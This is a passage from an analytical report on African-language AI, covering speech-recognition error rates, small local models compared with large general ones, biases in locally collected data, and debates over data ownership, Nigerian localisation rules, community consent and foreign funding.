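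RobotsMali's results are good evidence for Adekanmbi's technical claim. Its best model, which had already been trained on 30 hours of Bambara, got 45.5% of words wrong on a test drawn from the new recordings. After training on 98 more hours, it got 28.6% wrong. A much smaller model's error rate fell from 73.7% to 42.6%. An earlier version of the smaller model runs offline on cheap phones, in an app that teaches children to read.

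The gain was smaller on a harder test that included street interviews and radio, where the best model's error fell only from 47.1% to 38.1%. Native speakers slightly preferred a version trained on everyday speech from Malian radio archives, although its measured error was higher. The new recordings were clean and contained little French, so they prepared the model less well for how Malians talk.

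In Nigeria, Ogun (2026) combined about 2,200 hours of transcribed local speech with some 10,000 hours of untranscribed audio from sources such as radio shows and podcasts. Ogun used existing single-language recognisers to transcribe the second set, trained one model on everything, then had that model redo the machine transcripts and trained it again. The paper's title, *Sometin Beta Pass Notin*, is Pidgin for "something is better than nothing", and the idea is that a model can learn well from the transcripts of several mediocre recognisers.

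Average error across five languages fell from 36.6% for the single-language models to 26.1% for the combined one. It fell from 32.4% to 12.9% in Nigerian Pidgin and from 55.6% to 39.9% in Yoruba. The combined model also beat leading general multilingual systems on standard tests. Because the single-language models were also trained on local recordings, the improvement shows the value of using more local speech and using it better.

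An error rate of 40% in Yoruba is less bad than it sounds, because in a tonal language one wrong tone mark makes the whole word count as wrong. In another experiment in the workshop proceedings, a speech recogniser got 79% of Yoruba words wrong but only 15% of the underlying features of sound. A wrong tone can still change a word's meaning, since the Yoruba words for husband, hoe and vehicle differ only in tone.

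Local data can repair a foreign model, and none of these gains required Africans to start from scratch. RobotsMali and Ogun both adapted speech models from the American chipmaker NVIDIA. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) describes Meta's system for more than 1,600 languages, which also draws on local recording. Meta helped to fund African Next Voices, and Adebara is one of the system's authors.

### Small local models and large general ones

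EqualyzAI has compared AfroSLM with Google Translate in a demonstration, but the reported comparison included no scores. Nigeria's N-ATLaS and South Africa's MzansiLM are better evidence because independent or openly published tests compare them with general models.

N-ATLaS is a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), adapted with roughly 200,000 examples each in Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba. When Afolabi and colleagues asked models about Nigerian statistics in four Nigerian languages, N-ATLaS averaged 9.2% and GPT-5.6 averaged 27.0%. But Qwen3, which is almost 30 times as large as N-ATLaS, also averaged 9.2%, and Mistral Large 3, more than 80 times as large, averaged only 6.2%. A Nigerian hospital that wants to run a model on its own machines might therefore lose little by choosing N-ATLaS over these two larger models, though none of the three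 would be a safe source of statistics.

The test did not include the original Llama 3, so it does not show how much the local training helped. It does show that a model can write more fluently in one language than in another without answering questions more accurately in it. The developers' own raters preferred N-ATLaS's Igbo to its Yoruba, yet it answered 6% of the questions correctly in Igbo and 8% in Yoruba.

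*MzansiText and MzansiLM* (Lombard, Mawere and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a country can train a model from scratch. Its model, MzansiLM, has 125 million parameters and was trained on text in South Africa's 11 official written languages. Training took 27 hours on four processors. The table compares MzansiLM's best scores in isiXhosa, out of 100, with those of two much larger general models.

| Task in isiXhosa | MzansiLM (0.125 billion) | Llama 3 or 3.1 (70 billion) | Aya-101 (13 billion) |
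|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names in text | 48.4 | 8.2 | 0.0 |
| Sorting news by topic | 78.5 | 68.4 | 94.6 |
| Reading comprehension (guessing gives 25) | 29.4 | 41.3 | 65.9 |
| School mathematics | 2.4 | 18.8 | 4.4 |

MzansiLM beat the larger models at finding names, but it had trained on more than 5,000 examples of that task, while they had only instructions. AfriBERTa, an older African model of almost the same size but a different design, scored 85.0 on the same task. On reading comprehension, MzansiLM did little better than guessing. A small model can thus do one well-defined job cheaply, but these results are no reason to expect it to replace a general assistant.

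The model's training data was also less local than its name suggests. Lombard and colleagues used existing public text, about 84% of it in Afrikaans and English. When they limited each of those languages to a quarter of the data, the model got worse, apparently because too little text remained. IsiNdebele, which more than a million South Africans speak at home, made up 0.02% of the training data.

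Adapting an existing model uses scarce data better than building a new one. Another team in the workshop proceedings adapted Meta's translation model NLLB-200 using 13,865 pairs of sentences in English and Efik, a Nigerian language, and judged the result good enough to show that practical translation was feasible. This evidence favours AfroSLM's narrow focus on finance, but not building models from the ground up, as EqualyzAI boasts of doing.

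### Biases in local data

Locally collected data can still leave out some local speakers. RobotsMali chose to record in southern Mali, within 300 kilometres of the capital, because similar accents make training easier. The speakers were not balanced by gender, which Diarra and colleagues attribute to cultural and security constraints. In Kenya, the project plan for Kalenjin, a group of related dialects, named only two of them, Nandi and Kipsigis.

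The rules for transcribing speech can also distort it. When a Bambara speaker used a French word with French pronunciation, RobotsMali's transcribers replaced it with a tag. When a man said *ne ka véhicule* ("my vehicle"), the transcript recorded only "my" and a tag, omitting the word that would matter most in a voice assistant for mechanics.

Authentic speech also carries local prejudices. A study in the workshop proceedings found that Nigerian social media users used Pidgin disproportionately in hateful posts, particularly those against Hausa people, women and LGBTQ+ groups. A model trained on such posts could learn the insults along with the language.

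Adekanmbi has said that the two-round review ensures fairness and eliminates biases. The linguists can correct wrong transcripts and reject abusive sentences. Suppose 10,000 transcripts contain 500 errors and reviewers catch 80% of the remaining errors in each round. The first round leaves 100 errors and the second leaves 20. But if 9,000 of the recordings came from Lagos, the review would not fix that imbalance, because it doesn't add recordings from other places.

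Reviewers can also make the data worse. A linguist trained in standard Yoruba may "correct" a dialect word that the speaker used properly. El Oirghi, Gwadabe and Carpuat, also in the Chimoto and colleagues volume, compared machine translations in five African languages with versions that Wikipedia editors had revised. In three of the five languages, native speakers mostly preferred the unrevised version.

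To find which speakers are missing from its data, a company has to count its contributors by dialect, gender, age and region before training, then measure the model's errors for each group. RobotsMali published a breakdown of its speakers. The figures reported for EqualyzCrowd are totals, so they do not show how many of the 10,000 contributors are women or speak a Yoruba dialect from outside Lagos.

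## Who should own the data and the models?

Local data can improve a foreign company's model as much as an African company's, so the case for African ownership must depend on who earns the money and who makes the decisions. Adekanmbi has made that case briefly, mainly through a comparison with oil. He has a point about where the profits go but has said much less about the rights of the people whose voices are in the data.

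### The comparison with oil

"Ownership is power," Adekanmbi told TechCabal in 2025. "Infrastructure ownership makes you a leader." He said Nigeria had exported raw materials and imported refined products in oil and gas, and must not repeat that mistake with AI. With language data, repeating it would mean supplying recordings cheaply to foreign companies and then paying to use the models trained on them.

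He had already warned of "another form of colonialism" at EqualyzAI's event in February 2025, according to TechCabal. He was talking then about software that advises people in their own languages, and a Californian product that gave good advice in Yoruba might have addressed his concern. The oil comparison goes further because it requires Africans to own something.

Unlike oil, data can be copied and reused. If EqualyzAI sold its Yoruba recordings to Google, it would still have them and could train its own model on them. African Business' *Building AI on African terms* adds that data is not naturally scarce and gets its value from the computers, standards and labour that make it useful. This is a good objection to people who call data "the new oil" and treat possession of it as wealth. It barely affects Adekanmbi's version of the comparison, because he is complaining about who refines the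 data.

A rough calculation supports him. If a buyer paid $244 an hour, about the hourly cost of African Next Voices, EqualyzCrowd's 900 hours of speech would sell for about $220,000, or $22 for each of its 10,000 contributors. A voice assistant with 100,000 customers paying $1 a month would take in $1.2 million a year. The collection could be sold to several buyers, but each would need to pay only once.

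In *Toward Self-Determined AI Development in Africa*, Barrett (2026) compares data with cash crops instead. Foreign lenders pressed African countries to grow crops for export, and when prices fell the growers suffered far more than the investors. Barrett fears the same could happen with datasets collected mainly to make foreign models more diverse. If synthetic speech becomes good enough, for example, the price of Yoruba recordings could collapse. Barrett concludes that local data providers should own the collections and decide what goes into them.

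Adekanmbi also compares AI with mobile phones, which once cost hundreds of dollars and now cost as little as $20, and he expects AI devices to get cheaper too. But Africans have benefited greatly from phones that foreign companies designed and built, so importing a finished product is not always a mistake. It is a mistake when the buyer cannot switch supplier, or when the supplier gains control over something the buyer cannot do without.

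### Four kinds of control

"Sovereignty" can refer to where data are stored, who may use them, who owns the trained model, or who owns the computers. A country can have one of these without the others. A Lagos hospital might keep its records in a Nigerian data centre owned by an American company. Under a 2018 US law, the CLOUD Act, American authorities could still order the company to hand them over. If the hospital adapted Meta's Llama to its records, Meta would still set the licence terms for the underlying model.

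UpGPT runs offline or on a client's own machines, so the client can store its data locally and control its use more easily. A clinic, for example, can keep its questions about patients within the building. The client also owns the computers, although the chips in them are probably foreign. But running a model locally does not determine who owns the model, since a clinic could also run Llama offline.

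The data centre in Lagos's Lekki Free Zone, Hoodoo Technologies, mainly addresses access to computers. Alliance4AI, founded by the former Nvidia product manager Alex Tsado, helped set it up with DSN. It gives start-ups and researchers affordable access to graphics processing units, the chips that train and run most AI models. A Nigerian company can train a model there without sending its data abroad, though the model and the chips may still be foreign. Tsado does not expect Africa to match the United States, which he says is spending $500 billion on AI data centres and chips. He recommends cheap systems for jobs such as reading X-rays in rural clinics.

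Adekanmbi says sovereign AI requires talent and then infrastructure. Once a country is building both, he told TechCabal, "we can begin to talk about sovereign AI". The four kinds of control all depend on talent, because a country without engineers can own a data centre and still need a foreign company to run it. Kashifu Inuwa Abdullahi, who heads Nigeria's National Information Technology Development Agency (NITDA), asks for more than Adekanmbi does, saying that sovereignty must cover everything from internet connections to the models themselves (Naim, 2026, *GITEX Nigeria 2026 Opens With Call for Stronger Control Over AI, Data*).

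### Microsoft's case against strict localisation

Data localisation is a legal requirement to store or process data inside a country's borders. Akua Gyekye, a government affairs director at Microsoft, argues that strict localisation rules and limits on sending data abroad are holding African AI back. Gyekye notes in *Breaking data barriers* that 76% of African countries now have data protection laws, but that the rules remain fragmented.

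Suppose a start-up offers a health assistant in Hausa, which people speak in Nigeria, Niger and Ghana. If all three countries required local storage and processing, the start-up would need three sets of servers and three legal reviews. It might also be unable to combine its recordings into one training set, which would make its model worse in every country. Amazon could afford the extra servers and legal reviews much more easily than a company with 20 employees.

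Microsoft sells cloud computing, so it has an interest in rules that let customers use servers anywhere. In *We need to act with urgency to address the growing AI divide*, Microsoft says it is on pace to invest $50 billion by 2030 to bring AI to the Global South, partly through infrastructure.

People without that interest accept part of the argument. African Business also warns that broad localisation can cut companies off from shared data, but it defends local storage for sensitive government, health and electoral records. Gyekye, for her part, objects only to "overly restrictive" rules and concedes that the value of African data may go mostly elsewhere. She proposes partnerships that share the value more fairly, but no rule that would require companies to share it.

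In his reported statements, Adekanmbi has not called for a law to keep all African data in Africa. UpGPT lets a company choose to keep its data in its home country. Stricter rules would probably bring UpGPT customers, so Adekanmbi, like Microsoft, has a commercial interest in this dispute, but on the opposite side. He and Microsoft are also partners, as Data Science Nigeria has designed and run digital skills training with the company.

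### Nigerian rules in late 2026

Nigeria has no single law requiring all data to stay in the country, as Chambers' *Data Localisation in Nigeria* explains. The Data Protection Act of 2023 allows organisations to send personal data abroad if it stays properly protected. Three measures from 2026 set stricter rules for particular kinds of data.

- **Payments:** In June the central bank ordered banks and other payment companies to store and manage Nigerian payment data in Nigeria from 1 January 2027.
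- **Finance and government:** NITDA's *National Guideline for Cloud Computing in Nigeria 2026* (2026), a mandatory guideline, takes effect on the same day. It requires regulated financial institutions to keep all their financial data primarily in Nigeria.
- **Cloud policy:** In August the communications ministry released a policy that imposes no general localisation on commercial data. The Federal Ministry of Communications, Innovation & Digital Economy's *Federal Government Unveils National Digital Cloud Policy to Drive Investment* (2026) says the stricter requirements cover only defined kinds of government and regulated data.

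The ministry's policy divides that "sovereign data" into four levels, according to *Nigeria's National Digital Cloud Policy* (2026), a summary by the law firm Templars. National security data must stay in Nigeria, with the government holding the encryption keys. Highly sensitive data, such as health and biometric records, must be stored in Nigeria, but approved facilities elsewhere may be able to process it. Routine administrative records can be stored partly abroad if NITDA agrees, and public information can be stored anywhere. Officials who want to restrict data must show that no milder measure would be enough. These provisions still needed the president's approval when Templars wrote in late August.

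NITDA's guideline is stricter in places. It requires even routine administrative records to stay in Nigeria by default, but allows temporary waivers for foreign cloud companies that invest in the country. Its rule on financial data is also hard to reconcile with the ministry's promise to leave commercial data alone, so a cautious bank will follow the guideline.

Moving the data will be difficult. allAfrica's *Nigeria: 2027 Deadline* (2026) reported that the payments industry handles more than 14 billion digital transactions a year and that many institutions have spent years building on foreign clouds such as Amazon's. It also reported that the central bank said in late October that more than half of the financial industry was ready, so a large minority may not have been ready two months before the deadline. THISDAYLIVE's *CBN, NITDA Advance Sovereign Cloud Implementation, Data Localisation*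 (2026) reported that the central bank and NITDA were still working on localisation and a national "sovereign cloud" in November.

Under the guideline from Nigeria's NITDA, neither physical location nor ownership alone makes infrastructure sovereign. The guideline also requires Nigerian legal jurisdiction, operational control and audits. Foreign companies can still qualify to host sensitive data.

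These measures do little to address Adekanmbi's concern about language models. Under the ministry's policy, a private company's Yoruba recordings are ordinary commercial data. The company could sell them abroad if it followed the Data Protection Act, and the buyer would own any models it trained on them.

### Data as community property

Speakers at an AI summit in Abuja on 26 November 2025 argued that data belong to the people who produce them, according to TechCabal's *Delve into AI*. This view challenges African companies as well as foreign ones, because a farmer who signs away her recordings for a small fee is no better off if the company that profits from them is in Lagos rather than abroad.

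One working alternative presented at the summit was the Mozilla Data Collective, an online marketplace for datasets. Contributors keep ownership of their data and can either set a price or share it free under an open licence. They can also limit its use to purposes such as education. If a community sells a dataset for $10,000, it receives the full amount and the buyer pays an additional 5% fee ($500). Kiito Shilongo of the Mozilla Foundation added that compensation need not be money, since a community can also benefit from the tools built with its data.

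Oluwaseun Adepoju of Co-Creation Hub, a Nigerian technology centre, pointed to South Korea's MyData system, in which licensed companies let people move their financial records between banks. Voice data is harder to move because once a model has trained on a thousand speakers, its owner usually cannot remove one of them completely without retraining it. A language is also shared, so one Yoruba speaker cannot stop another from selling recordings. Communities therefore need to agree on terms before training starts, and somebody needs the authority to negotiate for them.

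Seyi Olufemi of NUBIA AI said that Africans must start making the tools themselves "before we start talking about compensation". Adekanmbi also emphasises building, although EqualyzCrowd pays its contributors. He said at Goalkeepers that he wants data "collected by the people", but he has not said publicly whether contributors may withdraw their recordings, restrict their use or share in later sales.

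### Chair and the right to refuse

Chenai Chair leads the Masakhane African Languages Hub, which funds and supports language datasets. In *Linguistic Diversity* (Chair, 2026), an interview published in February, she criticised how others now promote such datasets and advised, "Follow the money". She said that people laughed African researchers out of rooms some years ago when they asked for their languages to be included, but that the same work is fashionable now that companies see new markets.

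She worries, in part, that newcomers will push aside the communities that started the work, whose members may be unable to get a visa or pay for a flight to the meetings where decisions are made. She also warns that digitising a language can harm its speakers by making it easier for states and companies to monitor what people say, and that favouring some languages over others can worsen political tensions.

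African ownership of speech models would not prevent their use for surveillance. A Nigerian security agency could use a Nigerian-owned Hausa speech recogniser to search phone calls, and a more accurate recogniser would make the searches more effective. Preventing this requires limits on how the model is used, whoever owns it. Adekanmbi has called for policies against cloning people's voices, but his reported remarks do not cover surveillance.

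Chair also insists that communities may refuse to have their language recorded. She has seen younger people eager to take part while their elders said "absolutely not". She says she does not know who owns a language or who can give permission, but she thinks projects should consult language councils and local leaders, and accept a refusal. Adekanmbi has treated digitisation as a way to save languages and has not discussed communities that reject it. He and Chair agree that Africans should build the technology as well as supply the data.

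### Borrowed models and foreign money

EqualyzAI's own practice falls short of a strict standard of ownership. TechCabal describes the company's datasets as "proprietary", and EqualyzAI sells datasets as well as software. An African company, rather than the speakers, therefore controls the data. If EqualyzAI sells recordings to a foreign developer, it also exports some of the raw material that Adekanmbi wants Africans to refine.

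EqualyzAI's education tool, uLearn, depends on a foreign model. Chinedu reported that uLearn had recently been showcased as a great example of what people can build with Meta's Llama 2. The same article relayed EqualyzAI's claim to have built models "from the ground up". Both statements could be true if they refer to different products. Meta cannot easily take back a model once somebody has downloaded it, but it decides whether to release a better one. Its Llama 2 licence also barred users from improving most other language models with Llama 2's output.

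Foreign funders have even paid for advice on how Africa should govern and promote its own AI. In November 2024 the Gates Foundation gave DSN $99,820 to develop a framework for AI governance and policy that would encourage support for African innovation. The grant may still have been useful.

In September 2026 the Gates Foundation announced a much larger effort. Sixty organisations committed to a five-year goal of making AI usable for 3.4 billion people in their own languages, according to the foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026). The first signatories include Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. Adekanmbi leads two of the four Nigerian signatories, DSN and EqualyzAI.

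The text of the commitment, the Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, promises local ownership and benefits for the communities that take part. It also promises to make "non-proprietary data open to every builder", which apparently lets EqualyzAI keep its own datasets closed. The partners have not yet decided who will govern the coalition. Pollard (2026), in *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets*, reported that a secretariat would track each signatory's promises.

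Open data and African ownership can conflict. If a Ugandan laboratory releases 1,000 hours of recorded speech, a start-up in Kampala and Google can both use it, but Google has the computers, engineers and customers to profit from it quickly. Without the release, the start-up might have no data at all, so open licences help African developers build AI systems, but they do little to help them catch up with companies like Google.

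The LINGUA Africa grants show the same tension. The Microsoft AI for Good Lab, the Gates Foundation, Google.org and Chair's own hub run the programme, and Chair has praised it for supporting "African led AI solutions". She evidently objects to the terms of foreign support, not to the support itself. Microsoft's *LINGUA Africa Open Call* says winners are expected to release openly licensed resources. For the largest category of grant, it suggests up to $250,000 in cash and $400,000 in computing credits for Microsoft's and Google's clouds. At those maximums, the credits make up 62% of the support and are spent on the funders' own machines. Microsoft lists lead organisations based in Africa for 21 of the 26 winning projects. Neither DSN nor EqualyzAI leads a winning project.

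Borrowing foreign technology can still be a sensible route to independence. A country that wants to refine its own oil, for example, may buy its first refinery from abroad and learn to run it. African Business considers complete autonomy unrealistic in the near term and sees more room for African companies to adapt foreign models to local needs.

EqualyzAI could provide evidence of whether it is on that route. It could rebuild uLearn on a base model from another supplier and publish the results. If the tool worked equally well, Meta would have little power over it. The company could also report what share of its income comes from customers rather than grants and free computing, and whether that share is rising. So far DSN's funding has moved the other way, from Adekanmbi's own money to the Gates Foundation and other outside funders, though DSN was far smaller when he paid for it. A harder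 test will come when a large grant ends and somebody in Africa has to pay for the staff, computers and datasets.
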